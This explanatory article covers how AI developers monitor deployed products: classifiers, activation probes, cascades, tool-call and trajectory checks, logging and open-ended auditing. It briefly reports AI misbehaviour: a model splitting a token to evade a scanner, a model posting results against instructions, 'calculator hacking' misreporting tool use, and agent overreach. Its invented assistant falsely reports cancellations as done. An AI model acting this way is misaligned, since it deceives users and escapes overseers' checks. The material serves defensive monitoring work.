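# Monitoring AI products from the inside to catch new kinds of failure early

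## What monitoring inside a product is and why release tests are not enough

AI product monitoring means examining how an AI system behaves while people use it, so that its developer can notice and correct harmful or unwanted behaviour. Developers of large AI models test them before release, and these tests catch many problems. But once released, a chatbot or coding assistant receives millions of requests that no tester wrote, and some failures first appear in its responses to them. Developers have therefore begun to build software into the running product that checks its behaviour, and to assign staff to follow up on what the software flags.

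Monitoring can be needed before any public launch, because a developer's own staff often use a model first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model that could work alone for long periods failed during limited internal use in ways that the release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to it.

### The basic terms

Most of the examples use one invented product, an AI support assistant on a video-streaming company's website. The company has connected it to the billing system so that it can look up accounts, issue refunds and change subscriptions.

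*Deployment* is the use of a system for real work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the period after deployment as starting when a system is at least partly in working operation. The streaming company has therefore deployed the assistant even if it lets only one customer in a hundred try it.

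*Internal deployment* means that only the organisation that developed a system can use it. For example, a developer's engineers might run an unreleased coding model on the company's own code. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from development because the system is already performing tasks. They add that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and wider permissions, including the ability to launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that developers will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them.

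A *monitor* is software, often an AI model, that examines how a system is being used and flags possible problems. The streaming company might run a second model that checks each support conversation for signs that a customer has obtained someone else's account details. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly to mean any measurement after deployment, including field studies and incident tracking.

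Some monitors examine one message at a time, and others examine a whole *trajectory*, which is the sequence of messages, reasoning and actions in one run of an AI agent (a model that acts through tools). For the support assistant, a trajectory might contain a customer's request, an account lookup, a failed call to the billing system, a second call and the final reply. A sequence can be harmful even if each step looks harmless. For example, a model at OpenAI split an access token into two pieces to get it past a scanner.

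The reasoning in a trajectory is the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI describes its reasoning models this way in its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The support assistant might write in its chain of thought that the billing system had timed out, then reply to the customer without mentioning the problem. A monitor that reads both texts can catch the mismatch.

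A *grader* is a model with fixed instructions to judge whether an output shows one particular misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used graders for 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, including deceiving the user about tool use. A grader can only look for misbehaviour that someone has already described, so graders can miss new kinds of failure.

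A *novel failure* is a harmful or unwanted behaviour that the developer does not test or watch for. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, give the example of "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. Once a developer has named such a behaviour and written a grader for it, it is a known failure and the developer can count it, but the developer needs another method to notice it the first time.

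### Software in the product, staff in the team

The word "embedded" has two meanings in this field. It can describe software that runs as part of the product, such as a program at the streaming company that receives a copy of every conversation and every call to the billing system. It can also describe people who work beside the team that ships the product, and who know that the billing system changed on Monday because they were at the meeting. Embedded monitoring in the full sense combines the two, but a company can have one without the other. It might run monitors in every product but send the alerts to people who have never met the engineers, or place a safety specialist in a team that keeps no useful records.

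A central safety team works outside the product teams, setting safety standards and reviewing products across the company. It is well placed to notice the same fault in the support assistant and the company's search tool, but it is less likely to have heard about Monday's change.

Outside oversight comes from regulators, auditors and independent researchers, who do not answer to the company's managers. What they can learn depends heavily on the kind of deployment. A public product produces user reports and press coverage, and researchers can examine it themselves. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal deployment at all. An embedded outside evaluator is employed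 by another organisation but works inside the developer, with access close to that of its staff, which partly solves the problem of access.

### Why tests before release miss failures

A release test typically gives a model a fixed set of prompts and judges the answers. Williams and colleagues name three weaknesses of these tests. The first is coverage, because testers only write prompts for uses they have thought of. For the support assistant, they might test refunds, lost passwords and abusive customers, but not think to test a cancellation while the billing system is slow.

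Prompts in release tests also differ from ordinary ones, often on purpose. The GPT-5.4 Thinking documentation says that OpenAI made one set of test conversations deliberately difficult. Such tests help show how a model behaves under strain, but they give a poor estimate of how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. They also draw attention to dramatic requests, when the fault may lie in a routine one.

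The third weakness is that a model may recognise the test. Williams and colleagues found that a model could distinguish nearly all the standard tests they tried from ordinary traffic, largely by obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Recognition spoils a result only if it changes how the model behaves, but a developer who has only the test results cannot easily rule that out.

Even a perfectly representative test would be small compared with real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed models. Suppose a fault occurs at random in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it, while a product with a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases in that time. Jones and colleagues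 also sampled many answers to the same prompt and found that a model can occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt it nearly always handles safely. A test that takes one answer per prompt will usually record such a prompt as safe.

The systems around the model are also hard to copy. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But tools that would change real records return synthetic responses in the simulation, so the screening can miss faults that depend on how the live systems respond. The paper claims only that simulation helps with development decisions, and it recommends combining simulation with evaluation on live traffic.

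Release tests are still necessary because they can find a failure before anyone is exposed to it, whereas a monitor in a live product finds it only after it has happened, possibly to a customer. Developers can also improve the tests. Williams and colleagues propose replaying real conversations with the new model, and Jones and colleagues extrapolate from small test sets to large deployments. Both methods reduce the number of surprises, though neither group claims to eliminate them.

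### From software operations to NIST's six categories

Software companies were monitoring their running systems long before language models. Rao and colleagues trace the practice to DevOps, which combines writing software ("development") with running it ("operations") and automates the checks involved. The field was settling on DevOps by 2008. MLOps then applied automated monitoring to traditional machine-learning systems, and firms have since proposed "LLMOps" and "AgentOps" for language models and agents.

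The older tools are only partly suited to AI products. When a web server fails, it usually produces a clear sign, such as an error code or a slow response. A language model can give a wrong answer in fluent prose while every technical indicator stays normal. The same input can also produce different outputs, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. For these reasons, Rao and colleagues judge that DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

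Their report, NIST AI 800-4, divides the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. The examples in the last column are for the invented support assistant.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do refunds reach the right account? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often does the billing connection time out? |
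| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Do customers understand what the assistant has done? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a stranger talk it into revealing an address? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant rules? | Do cancellations meet consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do older customers fare worse as a group? |

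NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation developed these categories in stages. Its staff read 23 papers and drafted a scheme, with some help from three language models prompted to classify the abstracts. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' statements by theme. The literature review grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025.

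The result is a useful record of what practitioners find difficult, but it contains no trial of any monitor. Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methods and common terminology "nascent". One workshop attendee said that it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others lacked reliable sets of correct answers, without which nobody can work out a monitor's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags. Attendees also spoke of cost and competitive pressure. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of 9 March 2026, described AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space".

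Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a single fault can belong to several categories. A company can use the categories to check that it has not forgotten a whole area, but not to predict which fault will turn up next.

### One failure from first occurrence to containment

Suppose the streaming company installs a new version of its support assistant at nine on a Monday morning. When a customer asks to cancel and the billing system is slow, the new version sometimes pauses the subscription instead, because the pause command goes through faster. It then tells the customer that everything is done. Charges resume after 30 days. Nobody at the company has thought of this failure, so no test or grader covers it. It affects one conversation in 2,000. At 200,000 conversations a day, that is about 100 customers daily, the first of them within minutes of the installation.

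Detection happens on Wednesday at nine, when a monitor that groups similar conversations flags an unusual cluster of requests to cancel that end in a pause. An analyst opens the alert on Thursday, assumes the customers changed their minds, and moves on. Recognition happens on Friday at nine, when a billing engineer with the authority to withdraw the new version reads ten of the trajectories, sees that no customer had asked for a pause, and understands what is happening. She completes containment by one o'clock by restoring the old version. Finding the affected customers and correcting the model will take longer.

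*Detection delay* is the time from when a failure first occurs to when someone able to act on it recognizes it. Here it is four days, although the monitor raised its alert after two. The definition specifies someone able to act because an alert waiting in a queue doesn't protect anyone. An attendee at one of the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

For a failure that occurs at a steady rate, the harm follows from simple multiplication:

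$$H \approx r \times N \times (D + C)$$

Here $r$ is the share of conversations in which the failure occurs, $N$ the number of conversations a day, $D$ the detection delay in days and $C$ the time in days from recognition to containment. In the invented example, the failure reaches about 100 × (4 + 1/6), or 417 customers. Halving the containment time would have spared eight of them, while halving the detection delay would have spared 200. Without a monitor, the company would probably have learned of the failure only from the first wrong charges a month later, when about 3,000 customers had received a pause they did not want.

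A staged rollout, in which a company first releases a product to a small share of users, limits how many customers a failure reaches but can also delay its detection. With 1 per cent of the traffic, the failure reaches one customer a day, or two instead of 200 in the two days between alert and recognition. But if the monitor needs about 200 cases before the cluster stands out, collecting them takes 200 days, and the company will probably have widened the release long before that.

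The formula also assumes that each case does its harm separately and that the harm stops at containment, but some failures spread further. When an OpenAI model posted its results publicly against instructions, the company quickly closed the post, but other people had already used the contents. It is also usually unclear on the day of the alarm when the failure began. The streaming company can date the first wrong pause to Monday morning only if it kept that morning's trajectories.

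## Choosing where monitors attach and what they record

The streaming company's monitor could flag the incorrect pauses because it received both the customers' messages and the assistant's calls to the billing system. A monitor that received only the messages would have found nothing odd, since customers ask to cancel every day. A monitor can attach to a product in six main places, and the place determines what it can find.

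| Attachment point | What it shows | What it misses | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | What the user asked and what the model answered | Actions that the answer does not mention | None, if it runs during the answer | A second model reads every exchange |
| Internal activations | Signs of a known kind of content inside the model | Anything without labelled examples | None, if it runs during the answer | Almost nothing per request, once trained |
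| Single tool calls | The action the model is about to take | Harm that builds up over several steps | None, if it runs before the action | A short wait and a model call for each risky action |
| Whole trajectories | How requests, steps and results fit together | Consequences after the run ends | Usually until the run ends | Long texts to read |
| Service metrics | Unusual counts, errors and response times | The reasons behind the numbers | Minutes to days | Very little |
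| User reports | Harm that people noticed and minded | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Hours to months | Staff time to read and sort them |

Only the organisation that runs the model can read its activations. If the streaming company rents its model from a developer, it can use the other five.

### Inputs and outputs

The simplest monitor is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, applied to the main model's input and output. On Google's engineering podcast, *The Prodcast*, a product manager for Gemini safety described a common version, in which the company gives its rules to a second language model and asks it whether a piece of content breaks any of them. Staff can change such a filter almost immediately by rewriting the instructions.

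Monitoring both a model's inputs and its outputs adds to its running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system at Anthropic that uses a separate classifier for each. The system increased running costs by 23.7 per cent and caused extra refusals in 0.38 per cent of 5,000 sampled conversations.

Separate classifiers for prompts and answers also miss answers that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that calls dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The team, also at Anthropic, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. In attack tests, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts, but the monitoring used 50% more computation.

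Even an exchange classifier would not flag the incorrect pauses, because the error is in a billing command that neither the customer nor the assistant mentions.

### Internal activations

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are its *activations*. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes them as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

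$$s_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

Probes add little computation because the main model has already computed the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, about 21,000 times as many.

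Making probes work on real traffic is difficult. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14 per cent of short attacks but 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the average included hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code alongside the one harmful request. The team chose a design that averages scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts, which avoided a 22-fold increase in training cost, and it missed 3 per cent of the long attacks.

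| Test set | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses on attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
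| Misses on attacks hidden in a narrative | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues combine these and other results into one weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The probe's error was 2.64 per cent, and that of Flash, a full language model, was 2.04 per cent. Their introduction calls the probes "comparable" to language models, which fits these numbers better than their claim elsewhere that the probes outperform them. The probes read only users' prompts, not Gemini's answers. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini.

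### Cascades

A *cascade* runs a cheap check on everything and passes the uncertain cases to a more expensive one. The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds: it accepts the probe's result when the score is below the lower one or above the upper one, and sends requests with scores in between to a language model. When about 8 per cent of requests went to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. At one setting, a cascade outperformed Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

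Anthropic's version checks answers as well as prompts. A linear probe monitors every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent. The system used about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier did.

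Much of the flag rate's apparently large improvement on the 0.38 per cent of 2025 comes from a change of baseline. When the team rebuilt the older design for comparison, that design refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. The trial did not measure sensitivity on real traffic, since nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system let through. The evidence that it catches attacks comes from about 1,700 hours of deliberate attempts, in which testers found one serious vulnerability.

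Both teams had already defined the misuse they were looking for, which was cyberattacks at Google DeepMind and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic. Their results show where a monitor can sit and how little compute it can use. They do not show that it finds novel failures, because a probe learns from labelled examples and there are none for a failure nobody has seen before.

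The cost of a cascade is easy to work out. If $N$ is the number of conversations a day, $c_1$ the price of the cheap check, $c_2$ the price of the costly one and $p$ the share passed on, then the daily cost is

$$K = N\,(c_1 + p\,c_2)$$

Suppose the costly check costs 0.3 cents per conversation and the cheap one 0.1 cents (both prices are invented). Running the costly check on all of the streaming company's 200,000 daily conversations costs \$600 a day. A cascade that runs the cheap check on all of them and passes 10 per cent to the costly one costs \$200 plus \$60, or \$260 a day.

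The cheap check accounts for 77 per cent of that bill. Cunningham and colleagues report the same percentage for an earlier cascade of theirs, in which the first classifier cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 per cent. Halving the share passed on would save the streaming company only \$30 a day, while replacing the cheap check with a nearly free probe would save almost \$200. This explains why probes reduced costs so much.

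A serious weakness of this kind of cascade is that the costly check never receives cases that the cheap check fails to flag. If the cheap check flags 95 per cent of real cases and the costly one recognises 90 per cent of those, the cascade catches 85.5 per cent. A cheap check trained to spot account theft would flag almost none of the wrong pauses. The company could also send a random 1 per cent of conversations straight to the costly check, for \$6 a day. That sample would include about one wrong pause daily, though the costly check would need broader instructions than "look for account theft" to recognise it.

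### Single tool calls

When a model can take actions, a monitor can inspect each one before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. The agent used to ask its user before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93 per cent of the requests. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions.

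Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits inside the user's project. For every other action, the classifier first decides quickly whether to allow or block it, and is instructed to block if the case is unclear. If its first decision is to block, it reads the same material again and reasons through the case before making a final decision.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. The second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. The full system missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an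 employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), which does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

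The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve its commands, and withholds the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

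This check depends less on a list of known failures than the probes do. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user agrees. At the streaming company, a check with that rule could compare the user's request, "cancel my subscription", with the agent's pause command and block the command before it took effect. But it might let the pause through, because a pause is easy to reverse and the default blocking rules cover harms such as destroying data, leaking it or weakening security. Anthropic's tests used cases of overreach and data leaks, so they don't show how well the general rule works on other failures.

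### Whole trajectories

Some faults appear only across several steps. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) made this point about industrial AI before agents were common. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, they proposed checking a system's present state, recent past and likely near future together. Checking the present state can catch a value outside its limits, but detecting that a value is swinging back and forth requires checking the recent past.

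The only results were for the instant checks, on an AI system that inspects welds for the carmaker Renault. In a test on 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90 to 100 per cent of the images that were too blurred, dark or bright, but 21 to 32 per cent of its alarms were false. The slower checks were still in development.

Claude Code has a trajectory check for work that one agent delegates to another. Before the second agent returns its results, a classifier reads that agent's full history of actions, because a web page might have misled the agent partway through the task. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results. Anthropic does not report separate error rates for this step.

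Trajectory monitoring takes more computation when it has to catch problems quickly. Suppose a run has 50 steps of equal length. Reading it once at the end means reading 50 steps, but rereading everything after each step means reading 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275. Storing the computation for text that the monitor has already processed avoids much of this extra work. Alternatively, the monitor can check every ten steps, so that it reads 150 steps in total and is never more than ten steps behind.

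### Service metrics and user reports

Metrics can reveal a fault without anyone reading a conversation. If the support assistant normally pauses 300 subscriptions a day, the new version would pause about 400, and cancellations would fall by 100. The billing system already counts both, so a chart could show the change by Monday evening. But the chart would not show why the numbers changed, and managers might take fewer cancellations as good news. Rao and colleagues report that workshop attendees considered such usage data underused. They also describe logs scattered across many servers, which makes it hard to connect an odd number to the conversations behind it.

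User reports come from the people harmed, but most harm goes unreported. The product manager on Google's podcast said that thumbs-down buttons, comments and social media give only a "very partial glimpse" of what users experience. One attendee quoted by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A customer wrongly told that her cancellation is complete has no reason to be unhappy until the next charge. Internal users can report problems better because they often know what the system should have done.

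### Before the action or after it

A check before an action can prevent the harm, but it must be made quickly and without knowing the consequences. Its false alarms also interrupt people's work. Claude Code limits the interruptions by sending each refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions that the checks may have a small effect on running costs and waiting times.

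Having a person approve each action instead works poorly because people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The organisers changed the text of one approval request in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, a gap this large is good reason not to rely on routine human approval.

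A review after a run can cover the whole run, its results and similar runs by other users. In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to regrade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covered only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, and users chose their own mode.

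It makes sense to check irreversible actions before they happen and review the rest later. For example, an account deletion needs a check first, but a wrongly paused subscription can wait for review because it does no financial harm for 30 days. Later review matters most for novel failures because, if the company kept the records, investigators can search them for problems nobody had thought of when the actions took place.

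### What a log must contain

The product manager on Google's podcast argued that engineers need to see everything a product shows to its model. A product may combine instructions from several teams with data from several systems, and the instructions can contradict one another without anyone noticing. To reconstruct a wrong pause, the streaming company's billing engineer would need:

- every text the model received, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents;
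- the model's exact reply and any chain of thought available to the company, since a rerun may differ;
- each tool call, with its settings, its result and the times at which it started and ended;
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the connected software;
- what each monitor received, the score it gave, the threshold in force and what staff did about any alert;
- one identifier that links all these records across servers, and a coded account number that links a customer's separate conversations.

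The times are easy to leave out, but without them the engineer would see a cancellation attempt followed by a pause and couldn't tell that the slow billing system was the cause. The log also has to hold more than any single monitor reads. Claude Code's classifier works without tool results, but someone investigating its mistakes would need them.

### Access and retention

Such a log is also a detailed record of people's lives and work, so who can read it matters as much as what it contains. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, in June 2026, the company required business customers to let it store their data. According to *AI Advisory*, a summary of the terms by the security vendor JetStream Security, only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, their tools prevent them from exporting it, and every access is permanently recorded.

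According to Anthropic's help page from that month, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company keeps this data because it can detect some misuse only by connecting events across time and accounts.

Thirty days of logs can be too few to investigate a new kind of failure. The streaming company's wrong pauses lead to charges after 30 days, so with a 30-day log it would delete the first trajectories just as the first complaints arrived. A retention period should cover the slowest warning sign the company expects to rely on, plus time to investigate. The company could keep flagged trajectories and a random sample for six months, and delete the rest after one month.

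### Where monitoring has gaps

Many businesses do not let a developer keep their data. Under *zero data retention*, the developer stores neither the prompt nor the answer. Monitors can still run during the exchange, but nobody at the developer can review it later.

In August 2026 OpenAI proposed "Private Safety Processing" as a way to keep some oversight under this arrangement. It looks for patterns of misuse across related exchanges and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic moved in the same direction after customers objected to its data retention rule, a change that CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called a reversal. A later Anthropic help page describes an option, due in phases from autumn 2026, that lets customers with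 strict privacy duties keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Some of these designs are more useful than others for finding new kinds of failure. A narrow signal covers only what its designers defined, and it leaves the developer no text to search when a new question comes up. Records in the customer's own storage could help, but only if the customer allows new searches beyond the checks it agreed to at the start. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which summarise many conversations without showing staff the individual ones, are another compromise, but the more detail they remove to protect people, the easier it is to miss a rare fault.

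A different gap arises when firms build products on another company's model, because each company sees only part of the evidence. The developer of the model behind the support assistant may see prompts and answers but not know that a pause leads to a charge in 30 days. The streaming company knows its billing rules but cannot see that a gym chain using the same model has the same fault. Rao and colleagues found little routine exchange of such information, and privacy law or contracts can prevent firms from sharing their logs. Cloud platforms add another party. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks access to certain models until customers explicitly agree to share data with the model's developer.

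Monitoring is most limited for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that hosts such a model can monitor its own service, but the original developer receives no monitoring data from copies on other people's machines. One attendee at the NIST workshop called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." The developer therefore learns of failures mainly from user reports and outside research.

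Monitoring should have the fewest gaps in internal deployment. The developer runs the model, controls the tools and employs the users, so it can monitor at all six points and keep complete trajectories. Employees have a claim to privacy too, but the developer can tell them what it records and restrict who may read it. Internal models often have wide permissions, so incomplete logs are much harder to justify there than when a hospital or law firm uses a public product.

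## Finding failures that nobody has listed

A complete log lets investigators look up any conversation, but they still have to know which ones to open. The streaming company can't read 200,000 conversations a day, and its graders check only for known faults. To find a new failure, the company has to search the conversations for whatever seems out of place.

### Why a grader for a known fault misses a new one

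One of the 20 graders that Williams and colleagues ran on ChatGPT looks for "misrepresenting work completion", which means claiming to have finished a task without doing so. This description happens to fit the wrong pauses, because the assistant tells customers that it has done what they asked. A similar grader at the streaming company would probably flag many of the wrong pauses if it could read the billing commands.

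The company still might not notice anything new. The grader returns only a yes or a no, so the wrong pauses would be counted together with many other faults. Williams and colleagues measured this misbehaviour at 259 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, while the wrong pauses occur in 50 conversations per 100,000. If the support assistant had the same background rate as ChatGPT, the count would rise by about a fifth. In OpenAI's data, the rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than when a new model replaced it, so an analyst could easily mistake the rise for ordinary variation.

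A failure that resembles nothing on the list won't raise any count at all.

### Open-ended auditing

In an open-ended audit, the developer asks a model to describe anything unexpected in a sample of conversations, without giving it a list of faults. People then work out which descriptions point to a real failure.

The sample should be random so that the audit can find failures that existing monitors miss. A company can add more conversations from risky parts of the product, such as ones where the assistant changed an account, but it must correct for this when it estimates how common a fault is.

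Next, a model reads each conversation. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe a model used this way at OpenAI. They took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, and collected answers from 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each answer contained any behaviour it considered misaligned, returning a yes or no, a short justification and a description of the problem.

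Sheahan and Carroll used the results to rank the models, so their experiment doesn't show how many new kinds of failure such a judge would find. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. When they repeated the comparison with an older OpenAI model as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, but two judges from one company could share a bias.

The judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can read. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the chain of thought in a separate test with graders for known faults, the error in estimates of concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The support assistant's judge would need the billing commands and the company's rules as well as the chain of thought.

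Software then groups similar descriptions, and people read the conversations in each group. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of AI agents that choose and order products online, shows how to do this reading carefully. One researcher read some of the trajectories without any scheme and noted where an agent's reasoning or actions departed from the user's request. The notes became a codebook, a set of written questions about every trajectory, such as whether the agent had added a priority that the user never stated. The researchers treated the patterns they found as leads, and reported a failure only after confirming it in a controlled analysis that kept the agent's decision problem the same.

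Finally, the developer names the failure and writes a grader for it. Williams and colleagues add the new type to their list and then freeze the grader's instructions, because rewording them could change the measured rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

There is little evidence on how well a whole audit works. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but the company already knew about this behaviour when they ran the test, and it was fairly common. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of failure. They concluded that no common one existed by assuming that the audit never misses a type with at least ten cases in the sample, which nobody has tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) cautions that large-scale auditing will not catch every new failure.

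### Clio and the tools that followed

Grouping has the longest published record of any step. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's summarising tool of the same name groups conversations with Claude.

Clio first extracts *facets* from each conversation, which are attributes such as its language, its length or a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted. It turns the summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into $k$ clusters by looking for the $k$ centres that minimise

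$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert e_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$. In practice the algorithm assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats. Anthropic sometimes used many thousands of clusters.

A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description for the cluster. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, for example with 1,000 small clusters grouped into 100 larger ones, and those grouped into ten broad categories. Analysts can explore the hierarchy as a map and colour it by another facet, such as how often Claude refused.

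Four measures protect privacy. The model leaves private details out of both the conversation summaries and the cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a last check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent of the raw text contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. These figures come from an automated auditor that was right about 98 per cent of the time on a separate test set. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is a later study of extracting private information from Clio's output despite these measures.

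The accuracy figures for Clio date from 2024 and are based on Claude 3 models. Reviewers judged 96 per cent of 200 conversation summaries accurate and found that about 3 per cent of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. Tamkin and colleagues also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84 per cent, partly because the model was evasive when it wrote and sorted such material.

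These are good results for sorting conversations by topic. They provide little evidence about finding an unknown failure, because the correct topics were fixed in advance and each had about a thousand examples.

The better evidence comes from Anthropic's use of the system. Clio revealed a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because it doubted it had anticipated every risk. For this safety work, the company switches off the minimum cluster size and the last privacy check, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results.

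Clio can also reveal errors in existing monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, staff found that the classifiers had flagged harmless combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and had missed translations of sexually explicit text.

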